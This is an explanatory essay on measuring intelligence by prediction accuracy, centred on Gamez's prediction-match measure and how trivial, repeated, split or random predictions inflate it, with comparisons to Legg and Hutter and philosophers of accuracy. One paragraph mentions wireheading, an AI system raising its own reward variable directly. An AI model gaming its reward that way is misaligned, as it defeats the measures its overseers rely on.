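# Trivial predictions in prediction-based measures of intelligence

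## How can intelligence be measured by prediction?

A prediction-based measure of intelligence scores an agent by how accurately it predicts what will happen to it. An agent is any system that receives inputs from an environment and makes predictions, such as a person, a dog, a robot or a program that forecasts share prices. Each accurate prediction adds to the agent's score, and the agent with the higher total counts as more intelligent. Researchers who favour such measures hope to compare humans, animals and machines on one scale, which existing tests do badly or not at all.

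An agent can make accurate predictions while knowing little about its environment. For example, a prediction that a wall will still be there in a second is almost certainly right, but making it takes almost no knowledge of the world. An agent can also be right by luck or by predicting something it controls. Accurate predictions that need little or no knowledge of the environment are trivial predictions, and a measure that counts them at full value will overrate any agent that makes many of them. *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Gamez, 2021) describes a prediction-based measure in enough detail for others to check how far it has this problem and whether the problem can be fixed. Gamez developed the measure partly because he found faults in an older one that adds up rewards.

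### One scale for people, pigeons and programs

An IQ score compares a person with a population. Testers set the population's mean at 100 and usually count 15 points for each standard deviation above or below it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argued that a relative scale does not work for machines, and they wanted an absolute one instead. One machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology, so there is no stable group to compare a new machine with.

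With animals, even choosing the tasks is difficult. Gamez imagines a test for both people and pigeons. Arithmetic and spatial reasoning might suit both, but pigeons navigate better, so perhaps the test should include navigation too. Each further species adds its own speciality, until the test is a jumble. There is also no good way to check the results. If a test gave a low score to a physicist with a brilliant record, we would blame the test, but an octopus has no such record to compare with its score. Legg and Hutter remark that if intelligence were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might turn out to be the most intelligent life on earth.

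Machines present the opposite problem, because human tests can be too easy for them. Memory and mental arithmetic once looked like signs of intelligence, but any computer now has both. A programmer can write software that does well on IQ questions and is useless at everything else. A machine passes the Turing test if human judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The test therefore measures likeness to humans, and Gamez objects that it cannot measure an intelligence that is much greater than ours or simply different. There is still no common scale. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that the media still judge AI systems by IQ tests and college entrance exams, treating a machine's score as equivalent to a student's.

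### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter distilled experts' definitions of intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this mathematically using an agent and an environment that take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action.

In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will show before the coins settle. The guess (0, 1 or 2) is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but the environment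 determines what earns the reward, so the same scheme can represent a game, a puzzle or an exam.

The value V of an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. They then combine the values from infinitely many environments into one number. Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They take their measure of simplicity from algorithmic information theory.

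The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can print a string of a trillion zeros by repeating a loop. Almost none of the possible strings of a trillion coin tosses have a short program, because there are far more of these strings than there are short programs. For a typical one, we can do little better than write the string out in full. The complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program written for one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it.

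No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so in practice people estimate it by compression. A compressed file together with the software that unpacks it is a program that reproduces the original, so its length is at least the true complexity, though it may be far larger. For example, a short program can generate the digits of pi, but an ordinary file compressor compresses them no better than random digits.

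Compression is also closely tied to prediction, because better forecasts allow shorter files. A suitable code can store a symbol in one bit if the forecaster gave it a probability of one half, but needs three bits if the forecaster gave it one eighth. Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test. They report that the best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can draw on grammar, general knowledge and the course of the argument, needed about 1.

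With these pieces the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ (roughly, every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate) and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

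The justification for giving simple environments more weight is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Anyone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will continue it with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but nobody would call 58 the intelligent answer. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses does well on average when simple environments carry most of the weight. The formula also ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is one rather complicated environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the rest. A crude learner that only tallies which actions have led to reward after which observations ranks above Deep Blue.

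Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, and it was proposed as a definition, not a test. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, called it only asymptotically computable, meaning that one can approach the value in the limit but never know how close one is. A practical test would have to use a finite sample of environments and a substitute for K.

### What is wrong with reward?

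Gamez thinks the more basic problem is the use of reward itself. People pursue many rewards that have little to do with intelligence, such as drinking beer and watching Netflix. He also notes that clever people tend to set themselves goals they are less likely to reach, so they may end up with less reward than other people.

His arguments about machines are more damaging. A machine can have goals that it meets without effort. In an environment that consists of a single bit switching at random between 0 and 1, an agent could adopt as its goals all the patterns that the bit might follow over the next thousand steps. Whichever of these 2^1000 patterns occurs, the agent achieves a goal by doing nothing. If achieving goals brings rewards, it will get a high score.

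Differences in strength can also distort a reward-based measure of intelligence. Suppose two agents want to move a heavy rock 50 metres and work out the same sound plan. If only one is strong enough to carry it out, only that one gets the reward, even though they are equally intelligent. Another problem is that the reward in an AI system is a variable, which the system may be able to increase directly without acting on its environment. This is known as wireheading. Gamez adds that "reward" is only a human label. At the level of machine code, increasing a variable with that name is no different from increasing one named "punishment".

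Some of these objections do not apply to Legg and Hutter's definition. In their formal scheme, the environment gives the reward and determines what earns it, so an agent can neither invent easy goals for itself nor give itself reward. Muscles also belong to the environment, because the agent only outputs symbols and the environment converts them into physical actions such as pushing a rock. The objections do apply when someone uses a reward measure on an actual robot or animal and has to decide where the agent ends and what its reward is, as a universal test would require.

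The definition also depends on a reward function that someone supplies from outside, and no formal refinement removes this weakness. McCane (2026) points out this dependence in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* and asks whether the choice of reward function must be arbitrary. In Chen's practical example, a program plays a puzzle game for points, while a person plays the same game partly for fun and may give up some points to have more of it. Their scores then differ for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

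### Why prediction?

Gamez argues that an agent that could predict perfectly would know the consequences of every action open to it, and could choose the one most likely to achieve its goals, whatever they were. An agent's predictions show what it understands, separately from its goals and physical abilities. For example, a weak agent and a strong one can predict equally well how a rock would move if somebody pushed it.

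An example from Legg and Hutter supports him, although they use it to make a point about Occam's razor. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". He hands the player the note if the answer is yes and keeps it if the answer is no. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player will be saying yes. But the player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Counting rewards would favour that player, even though the intelligent player's expectation was better founded.

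Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, argue from biology that intelligent behaviour in organisms is a matter of keeping control in an uncertain environment, which requires accurate prediction because reacting after the event is often too slow or uses too many resources. A tick sits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off, and then lets go. It is in effect predicting that there is an animal underneath, and if it is wrong it has a long climb back. A rat in a Y-shaped maze first runs down both arms to look for food. Once it has learned the layout, it pauses at the fork, and cells in its hippocampus become active as if it were already moving. The rat tries out the two routes in its head, which takes much less energy than running them.

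Some neuroscientists go further and hold that the brain's main function is prediction. They think each layer of the brain predicts the activity of the layer below, and the lower layer sends back the error in that prediction. Gamez draws on this theory and says that it fits both our experience and what we know about the brain, but he concedes that there is little evidence for it. The case for his measure does not need the theory and should not depend on it.

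Showing that prediction is all there is to intelligence is harder, and its advocates mostly don't claim this. Gamez calls prediction the most important component of intelligence, but he also makes the stronger claim that an accurate measure of prediction is an accurate measure of intelligence. Poth and colleagues say explicitly that prediction is not enough, because an organism must also apply its predictions to new situations and adapt them to the details it finds there. Chen compares six definitions of intelligence and rates predictive ability highly for its explanatory power and testability, but finds that it doesn't explain how an agent benefits from its predictions. He therefore adds the ability to benefit from them as a second ingredient. Legg and Hutter made a similar objection to tests in which the subject only watches and answers, writing that success in the real world takes more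 than being an "insightful spectator".

A forecaster that never acts could get full marks on Gamez's measure. Whether this is a defect depends on the measure's purpose. If the aim is to separate understanding from physical ability and motivation, this result is expected.

### What should a prediction agree with?

It is not obvious what a prediction must agree with to be accurate. Gamez considers a robot, a dog and a human in the same room. The robot, a basic version of the Khepera research robot, has only ultrasonic distance sensors, so it can detect at best a flat plan of the objects at its own height. The dog perceives the room in three dimensions, with limited colour and rich smells. The human perceives plenty of colour and less smell, and can see at a glance that a patch of colours on the wall is a map.

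No single description of the room is a fair standard for scoring the human, the dog and the robot. Physics would describe the room as a distribution of elementary particles, but no instrument could measure that fully, and none of the three makes predictions about it. It would also be absurd to mark the human down for failing to predict smells, or the dog for failing to predict colours it cannot see. Gamez concludes that the only fair procedure is to compare each agent's predictions with that agent's own later internal states. An internal state is a variable inside the agent, such as a sensor reading, whose future values the agent predicts. The robot, for example, predicts its distance readings and is scored against the readings it later receives.

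Better senses still help with prediction. When a ball bounces around the room, the human and the dog can follow it and predict its path. The robot's distance readings show only something that occasionally appears and then vanishes, which is very hard to predict. So, at least in this case, the procedure does not give the robot an advantage for perceiving less of the world.

Gamez admits that this approach has a drawback. An observer must decide which variables inside the agent count as internal states and which count as predictions. In a brain, the candidates include single neurons, groups of neurons and electromagnetic waves. In a computer, they might be the variables that the programmer named or the raw contents of memory. Gamez suggests that we may have to be content with a reasonable choice.

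### The prediction match

A prediction in this scheme is a probability distribution, a list of possible values with a probability for each. An agent might predict that one of its sensors will read 35 with probability 0.7 and 37 with probability 0.3. It can also predict when an event will happen, giving a probability of 0.2 to two seconds from now, 0.5 to three and 0.3 to four.

To compare the predicted distribution P with the actual distribution Q, Gamez uses the Hellinger distance:

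H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √[ Σ (√p − √q)² ]

The sum runs over the possible values, and p and q are the probabilities that P and Q assign to each. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no value in common. The prediction match is 1 − H(P, Q), so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a complete miss scores 0.

The agent predicted 35 with probability 0.7 and 37 with probability 0.3. Suppose the two readings are in fact equally likely. The square roots of the predicted probabilities are 0.837 and 0.548, and the square root of 0.5 is 0.707, so the differences are 0.130 and −0.159. Their squares add up to 0.042, the square root of that is 0.205, and dividing by √2 gives a distance of 0.145. The match is therefore 0.855, so a fairly large error in the probabilities has lowered it only a little. If the sensor had always read 35, the match would have been 0.596. If it had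 always read 36, which the agent thought impossible, the match would have been 0.

Q needs to be a distribution rather than a single reading so that an agent isn't penalized for correctly predicting an uncertain outcome. Suppose the agent predicts a 70% chance that the sensor will read 35 and a 30% chance that it will read 37, and these are the true probabilities. Against the true distribution, the match is 1. Against one reading at a time, the same prediction would score 0.596 when the sensor read 35 and 0.327 when it read 37, an average of about 0.515, so the agent would lose nearly half its score. Anyone applying the measure therefore needs to know the true probabilities, which are not readily available in most real environments.

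To score the agent in an environment e, Gamez adds up all its matches:

PMₑ = Σₛ Σᵢ Σₜ [ 1 − H(Pᵢₜ, Iᵢₜ) ]

Here i runs over the agent's internal states and t over the times for which it makes predictions. Pᵢₜ is the distribution that the agent predicts for internal state i at time t, and Iᵢₜ is the distribution that actually occurs. The index s runs over the distinct states of the environment, and what counts as distinct depends on the agent. For example, a light that flashes red then green and one that flashes green then red are distinct states only for an agent that can detect colour. With ten distinct environment states, four internal states and three time steps, the sum has 120 matches, and a flawless predictor scores 120. Gamez then multiplies the sum by a factor for complexity, since simple environments are easier to predict.

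### The maze

Gamez tried the measure on a small simulated agent in a set of mazes. Each maze consists of walls, empty squares and squares that hold a reward. The agent's four sensors register what is in the square it occupies and in the squares in front of it, to its left and to its right. It can turn left or right or try to jump forward, which fails if a wall is in the way. Before each action, it predicts its next sensor readings from what followed similar actions in the past. When it has no relevant experience, it gives every possible reading the same probability.

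Gamez could measure the actual probabilities here because the maze was small and he had built it. He first switched off the agent's learning and had the system try every possible movement in every location, recording the readings that followed. This yields distributions rather than certainties because several squares can look alike to the agent. Suppose four squares produce the same four readings, and a jump forward leaves the agent facing a wall from three of them and an empty square from the fourth. The actual distribution for the front sensor after that jump is 0.75 for a wall and 0.25 for an empty square. An agent that predicts as well as its current readings allow will predict these same probabilities.

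Gamez then switched learning on and let the agent explore. After each movement, the program compared the predicted distributions with the recorded ones and updated the score, which produced a curve of the agent's intelligence over time. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is stored knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to deal with what is new. Gamez took the running score as a measure of crystallised intelligence and its rate of change as a measure of fluid intelligence. He calculated the rate by fitting a smooth curve to the score and taking the slope.

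The experiment showed only that a computer can calculate both quantities in real time for a small agent in a small maze, and that the score changes with the agent's knowledge as it explores. Gamez called the work preliminary, and he has since added a test with an agent that predicts time series, using *P*, a later version of the measure (Gamez, 2025). The 2021 paper doesn't compare agents of different ability or report results for humans or animals, so it leaves open whether the measure would rank them sensibly. The method also required switching off the agent's learning and testing every possible movement at every position in the maze, which would be impossible with a dog in a room. Gamez accepts that outside small systems the score will have to be estimated from a sample of states.

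## Why does adding up accurate predictions reward easy ones?

In Gamez's sum, a match is never less than 0, so an extra prediction cannot lower the total. The total equals the number of predictions multiplied by their average match. An agent can therefore raise its score by improving its predictions or by making more of them.

Suppose one agent makes 1,000 predictions that a wall will stay where it is, each with a match of 1. Another makes 10 hard predictions, such as where people in a crowd will walk next, each with a match of 0.9. Before any adjustment for complexity, the wall agent scores 1,000 and the crowd agent scores 9. Even with perfect predictions, the crowd agent would score only 10. Enough bad predictions would also beat its score of 9, since 91 predictions with a match of 0.1 add up to 9.1.

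The wall agent could have reached 1,000 by knowing 1,000 different easy facts about walls, floors and furniture, or by predicting a single wall at 1,000 successive moments. Gamez's sum runs over time steps, so an agent that predicts every tenth of a second gets ten times as many matches as one that predicts every second, when both watch the same wall for the same length of time.

Splitting one fact into many variables has a similar effect. Suppose a distance sensor gives readings from 0 to 255, which a computer stores as eight binary digits. A correct prediction earns 1 point if the observer treats the reading as one internal state, but 8 if the observer treats each digit as a separate internal state. Splitting the reading can also earn points for a wrong prediction. An agent that is certain of 35 when the reading turns out to be 36 scores 0 if the reading is one state. But in binary 35 is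 00100011 and 36 is 00100100, so the first five digits match and the agent scores 5 out of 8 if each digit is a state.

Dividing the total by the number of predictions stops an agent from gaining by repetition, but the wall agent still wins, by 1 to 0.9. Averaging also introduces a penalty for attempting hard predictions. If the wall agent also made the 10 hard predictions and matched the crowd agent on them, its average would fall from 1 to 0.999, even though it would have shown more understanding. Any agent that chooses what to predict can protect its average by leaving out the hard cases, as a forecaster can by picking easy questions.

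Averaging would do no harm if an examiner gave every agent the same list of things to predict, but Gamez's measure has no such list because it scores each agent on its own internal states. When the examiner has to estimate the score from a sample of situations, an agent that spends its time facing a wall will fill the sample with easy cases.

Ethicists met this problem earlier when comparing populations. Derek Parfit pointed out that if we add up wellbeing, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living comes out better than a smaller population of very happy people. He called this the repugnant conclusion. *Repugnant Accuracy*, a paper on the value of accurate beliefs, argues that the only plausible way to avoid the same conclusion about beliefs is to say that accuracy about certain propositions has little or no value. The paper also proves that this move is incompatible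 with the standard arguments that use accuracy to show that degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability. Intuitively, if accuracy about a proposition is worth nothing, an agent loses nothing by holding an absurd degree of confidence in it. A measure of intelligence doesn't depend on those arguments, so it can give some predictions a weight of zero, but it then needs a rule for deciding which ones.

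### What counts as one prediction?

Both the sum and the average assume that an agent makes a definite number of predictions. One way to avoid this assumption is to use a score that stays the same however we divide the predictions up. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, recommends scoring a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.8 to a blue sky and, if the sky is blue, 0.9 to dry ground, and both happen. We can treat this as two questions or as one question with four possible answers (blue and dry, blue and wet, grey and dry, grey and wet). The agent's probability for blue and dry is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Using logarithms to base 2, it loses 0.32 bits on the sky and 0.15 on the ground, for a total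 of 0.47, and it also loses 0.47 bits on the combined question.

Gamez's prediction match lacks this property. If the sky is in fact certain to be blue and the ground certain to be dry, the two separate predictions have matches of 0.675 and 0.773, which add up to about 1.45. The combined prediction has a match of 0.611. The observer can therefore more than double the agent's score by asking about the sky and the ground separately.

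Logarithmic scoring removes the reward for making more predictions, but it doesn't reward harder ones. An outcome predicted with a probability of 1 scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so a thousand certain predictions about the wall score the same as one. But 0 is also the highest possible score. The crowd agent can't be certain of anything, so it loses points on every prediction, while the wall agent loses none. An agent that makes no predictions also loses none.

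The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement concludes that predictions can be scored objectively, at least when a forecaster predicts "I'm going to see X" and then sees whether X happens. Its examples include the colour of the sky outside a window, the next word on a web page and the next street sign on the way to the airport. It adds that minds with the same starting information tend to converge on the same predictions as they improve. For example, almost any program that becomes good at predicting a webcam's view of the sky will predict blue, grey or black, and none will predict plaid.

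This argument holds for two programs that watch the same webcam and have to predict the same next frame, because someone has already chosen what they must predict, and their predictions can be checked against the actual frame. But it doesn't help compare a program that predicts the sky with a dog that predicts smells, or decide whether a thousand easy questions belong on the list, and a universal measure has to do both.

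### When the ranking depends on the variables

When two forecasters predict the same facts, which one is more accurate can depend on the choice of variables. The philosopher David Miller made the general argument in *The accuracy of predictions* (1975). Fitelson (2011) gives a small example in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*. Two hypotheses predict two quantities, u and v, which might be the velocities of two objects. We can describe the same situation using two other quantities, a = v − 2u and b = 2v − 3u.

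| | u | v | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Truth | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

Hypothesis 2 is closer to the truth about both u and v, and is exactly right about v, where Hypothesis 1 is wrong by 0.225. But Hypothesis 1 is closer to the truth about both a and b, and is exactly right about b, where Hypothesis 2 is wrong by 0.3. The hypotheses are the same in both comparisons, since anyone who knows u and v can work out a and b.

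a and b are no more artificial than u and v. We constructed a and b from u and v, but we can equally well construct u and v from a and b: u = b − 2a and v = 2b − 3a. Someone who grew up measuring a and b would think u and v were the artificial ones.

Miller also had a version with weather, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that it is hot, rainy and windy. Forecaster A says that it is not hot but is rainy and windy, which is one mistake. Forecaster C says that it is not hot, not rainy and not windy, which is three. Now call the weather "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. Forecaster A has implied that it is none of these, which is three mistakes. Forecaster C has implied that it is not hot but is minnesotan and arizonan, which is only one.

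The weather example applies directly to Gamez's measure. If the forecasters are certain, each correctly predicted variable has a match of 1 and each wrong one a match of 0. With hot, rainy and windy as the internal states, A scores 2 and C scores 0. With hot, minnesotan and arizonan, C scores 2 and A scores 0. The observer chooses the internal states and can therefore decide which forecaster scores higher. Treating the whole weather as one variable with eight possible values would prevent this reversal, but A and C would then both score 0, and A would get no credit for being right about the rain.

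The most natural reply is that some variables are more basic than others. On this view, heat and rain are genuine features of the world, while being minnesotan is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious option and mentions the view that we will learn from mature physics which properties are genuine. Until then, we may not know which variables to use when judging who is closer to the truth. For Gamez's measure, one could use the variables that the agent's sensors respond to. That is reasonable for a simple robot with a few distance sensors, but in a brain or a large computer program, as Gamez admits, there are many candidates.

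Others deny that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In the first vocabulary, A's weather differs from the actual weather in only one respect, so the two are close. In the second, they are as far apart as possible. If a possibility is defined partly by its relations to other possibilities, then the two descriptions have different meanings and there is no contradiction. A serious drawback of this view is that two groups of meteorologists could study the same storm and reach corresponding conclusions, yet one could be close to the truth and the other far from it. Nothing would determine which group was doing better.

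Barnes, in *The language dependence of accuracy*, accepts Miller's result and compares false theories by the soundness of the measurement procedures that produced them instead of by their accuracy. That soundness doesn't depend on the vocabulary. He later proposed another standard that doesn't depend on vocabulary, based on how close a theory comes to the right causal explanation. Under either standard, someone using predictions to measure intelligence would have to find out how the agent arrived at them, which is much harder with an octopus than with a published theory.

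Asking for probabilities instead of single values doesn't automatically solve the problem. Fitelson considers someone who is 1/2 confident that a statement is true and 1/4 confident that it is false. These confidences are incoherent because they don't add up to 1. By the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors, confidences of 5/8 and 3/8 are more accurate whether or not the statement is true. But he constructs two other quantities, interchangeable with the original pair, for which the incoherent person is more accurate in both cases. This assumes that estimating one quantity commits someone to the corresponding estimate of the other. Fitelson notes that the assumption fails if estimates are expected values and the translation is non-linear, as his is. For example, if a number is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its expected value is 2, but the expected value of its square is 5, not 4.

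A better solution is to score the probability a forecaster gives to the complete outcome. Forster (2002), in *The new science of simplicity*, defines predictive accuracy as the expected log-likelihood of future data, which is the average logarithmic score a forecaster can expect. Changing the weather vocabulary only renames the eight possible states, so the probability a forecaster gave to the actual state doesn't change, and neither does the score. With continuous quantities such as u and v, a change of variables rescales both forecasters' probabilities by the same factor, so the difference between their scores stays the same. Miller's reversal is therefore a problem for any measure that scores variables separately and adds up the results, as Gamez's does, but not for comparing two forecasters who give probabilities for the same complete set of outcomes.

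### Trivial truths

Philosophers of knowledge disagree about whether collecting trivial truths has any value. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, discusses an argument that most of them accept. According to this argument, any inquirer would rather learn that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity than learn how many millimetres separate two grains of sand. If inquirers wanted only truth, memorising telephone directories would be one of the best uses of their time. So, the argument goes, they must want something more than truth, such as importance.

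Treanor rejects this argument because it assumes that each sentence contains the same amount of truth. We would rather know that a man has a daughter and a son than only that he has a daughter, because we want more truth, not something other than truth. The sentence about stars also contains several truths, including that stars form and that they form from clouds of hydrogen. Even the sentence about sand contains one, three or five truths, depending on how fully we spell it out. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky in swigs, though swigs are closer to equal in size than sentences are in truth.

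If he is right, a raw count of predictions is flawed regardless of which ones matter. The prediction that a star will form may have more content than the prediction that a wall will stay put, but each counts as one.

Breaking everything down into the smallest possible truths would not help either. In *The Measure of Knowledge*, Treanor (2013) imagines two people with extraordinary minds. Smith travels the world and learns everything in a 30-volume encyclopedia. Jones spends his life in a windowless room, repeatedly pulling out a tape measure and memorising each reading. For every smallest truth that Smith learns, Jones learns one about his tape measure, so they know equally many truths, but Smith plainly knows more. It is difficult to correct for this with a simple rule. A rule that discounted only what is easy to guess would still give Jones full credit, because nobody outside the room could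 have guessed the readings.

Treanor instead measures knowledge by how closely a person's picture of the world resembles the world. Smith's picture resembles it well, while Jones's contains no errors but leaves nearly everything out. This fits the example, but any two things share infinitely many properties, so measuring resemblance requires choosing which properties count, which raises the problem of choosing the genuine variables again.

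Habgood-Coote, in *Knowing More (About Questions)*, thinks that counting can work if we count how many of a question's possible complete answers a person's knowledge rules out. The person who can rule out more knows more about the question. Suppose we want to know which of three people came to a party. There are eight complete answers, from nobody to all three. Knowing that Ann came rules out four, and knowing that Ann and Bob came rules out six. Restating a fact in more sentences doesn't raise the count, because an answer can be ruled out only once. Jones learns nothing about how stars form from his tape measure, so he scores zero on that question.

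Comparing knowledge by counting answers requires a question, which usually comes from the context. Habgood-Coote finds a bare claim such as "Dorcas knows more than Xenia" incomplete, and thinks the natural response is "what about?". A universal measure of intelligence makes this kind of bare comparison. Before it can count answers, someone must choose the questions and decide how much weight to give each, and an agent that knows a lot about walls will score well if most of the questions are about walls.

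### Counting predictions by their worth

Perhaps a prediction should count according to how much good it does. Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis defines intelligence as the ability to make predictions and benefit from them. He is concerned that weather and earthquake forecasting systems would count as intelligent if prediction were enough. He also imagines two people who both foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. A measure of prediction alone would rate them equally.

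Chen calls the added ingredient gainability, the capacity to get good results by acting on predictions. It requires an agent to think of possible actions and to judge how good a situation is for it. For example, a student who finds ten solutions to a mathematical problem is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who finds only one or two. Chen treats this inventiveness as separate from prediction, and accepts that an agent that predicts poorly may still be highly intelligent because it thinks of many possible actions.

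Weighting predictions by their benefit would remove some of the inflation. Free information adds to the expected value of a choice only if it could change the agent's decision, according to a theorem in decision theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Once an agent has predicted that a wall will still be there and has decided to walk round it, repeating the prediction another 999 times doesn't change that decision. Jones's tape readings would also be worthless unless he had some use for them.

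But benefit is different from difficulty, so a score based on benefit could rank an easy prediction above a hard one. Predicting that the floor will hold is about as easy as prediction gets, but it would earn full marks because an agent that got it wrong might never dare to move. Chen himself counts quick, effortless predictions as part of intelligence, such as seeing a countdown and knowing which number comes next. Physicists spent billions of dollars testing a harder prediction, that the Higgs boson exists, but a score based on benefit might give it no marks. The encyclopedia uses this case to argue that some knowledge is worth having even if it changes nobody's decisions.

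The larger problem is that what counts as a benefit depends on what someone wants. Chen says that the agent itself assigns value to situations, and he accepts that a person who sacrifices their own interests for their family can be acting intelligently. He also accepts that observers will disagree. If an animal licks its wound, an observer who thinks licking helps the wound heal will call this intelligent, and one who thinks it causes infection will not. Chen replies that our ordinary idea of intelligence is partly subjective anyway. That may be true, but a tester who wants to compare a person, a pigeon and a program needs a number that doesn't depend on the observer.

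To produce that number, the tester would have to know what each agent wants and how much it values each result. In an example from the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If one of them ends up with a pineapple pizza, we can't tell whether that person did well until we know which of them it was. Gamez turned to prediction to avoid scores that depend on goals, but weighting predictions by their benefits brings that dependence back, so an agent that wants very little can once again score well by getting it.

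## Why can random guessing score well?

Someone who guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options per question can expect to get a quarter of the marks. Gamez admits that his measure has a similar weakness. When an agent guesses at random, its predicted distributions usually overlap a little with the actual ones, and any overlap earns points. He suggests subtracting the match that a random distribution would get, but he doesn't calculate how large that match is. The figures below follow from his formula but are not his.

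Suppose a sensor has k possible values and one of them is certain to occur. An agent that has no idea which one gives each value a probability of 1/k. Because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, the square of the Hellinger distance simplifies to 1 − Σ√(pq). Only the value that occurs contributes to this sum, and it contributes 1/√k. The match of the even guess is therefore

1 − √(1 − 1/√k)

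| Possible values (k) | Match of an even guess | Chance of picking the right value (1/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.459 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.293 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.010 |

When the number of values, k, is large, the match is roughly 1/(2√k), so halving it takes four times as many values, whereas doubling the number of options on a multiple-choice test halves a guesser's marks.

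The right-hand column also gives the average match of an agent that picks one value at random and declares it certain. If an agent instead chooses its probabilities at random, with two values and every split equally likely, its match averages 0.467. Gamez's "random distribution" could mean any of these, and the chance level depends on which one is meant. With 100 values, the even guess scores five times as high as the random pick.

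The score from random guessing also depends on how the observer divides the variables. If the distance sensor's whole reading, from 0 to 255, is one internal state, an even guess has a match of 0.03. If each of the reading's eight binary digits is a state, the guess scores 0.459 on each, or 3.67 of the 8 points available.

Gamez's maze agent guesses evenly like this until it has some experience. If a sensor can register an empty square, a wall or a reward, the untrained agent has a match of 0.35 wherever the next reading is certain. That is about a third of the maximum score, before the adjustment for complexity.

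### Full marks for ignorance

An even guess scores better still when the outcome itself is uncertain. In the maze, the untrained agent's match rises from 0.35 to 0.54 after a jump that leaves it facing a wall with probability 0.75 and an empty square with probability 0.25.

With a fair coin, the match rises to 1. An agent that knows nothing about the coin predicts 50/50, which happens to be the actual distribution. Someone who has tossed the coin ten thousand times makes the same prediction and gets the same score. The 50/50 guess scores lower as the coin becomes more biased and there is more to learn about it. Its match is 0.93 if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 0.82 at 75%, and 0.68 at 90%.

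Gamez used a bit that switches at random between 0 and 1 to show that an agent could collect rewards without effort. The same bit is a problem for his own measure, because an agent that predicts 50/50 at each of a thousand steps scores 1,000 before the adjustment for complexity, and no agent can score higher.

The ignorant agent's 50/50 prediction is correct for a single coin, so a measure of accuracy should give it credit. A test with enough predictable events would expose the agent's ignorance, because it would also predict 50/50 for tomorrow's sunrise. But Gamez's measure adds up matches over whatever the agent's sensors register. An agent with a thousand sensors that pick up only static would get a thousand perfect matches at every step, and poor predictions elsewhere would not subtract from them.

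### Guessing from long-run frequencies

A guesser that knows how often each outcome occurs can also do well in predictable environments. In a town where it rains on 5% of days, with no pattern that the guesser knows of, someone who says "no rain" every day is right 95% of the time without looking at the sky. Critics of John Finley's tornado forecasts made much the same point in the 1880s. Someone who says "rain" on a random 5% of days is right slightly less often, 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

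A more careful guesser announces a 5% chance of rain every day. We can judge this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower is better. The forecaster loses 0.95² on 5% of days and 0.05² on the rest, an average of 0.0475. Saying 50% every day would cost 0.25. (Some versions of the score also count the error in the probability of no rain, which doubles every figure.)

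The constant 5% forecast's score on Gamez's measure depends on what the observer takes as the actual distribution. If the agent's sensors give it no way to tell one day from another, the actual distribution is a 5% chance of rain every day, and the match is 1. If a better-informed observer could tell in advance exactly which days would be wet, the actual distribution is certain rain on those days and certain dryness on the others. By this stricter standard, the constant forecast, which uses only the overall frequency of rain, has a match of 0.84 on dry days and 0.12 on wet ones, an average of 0.80 across all days.

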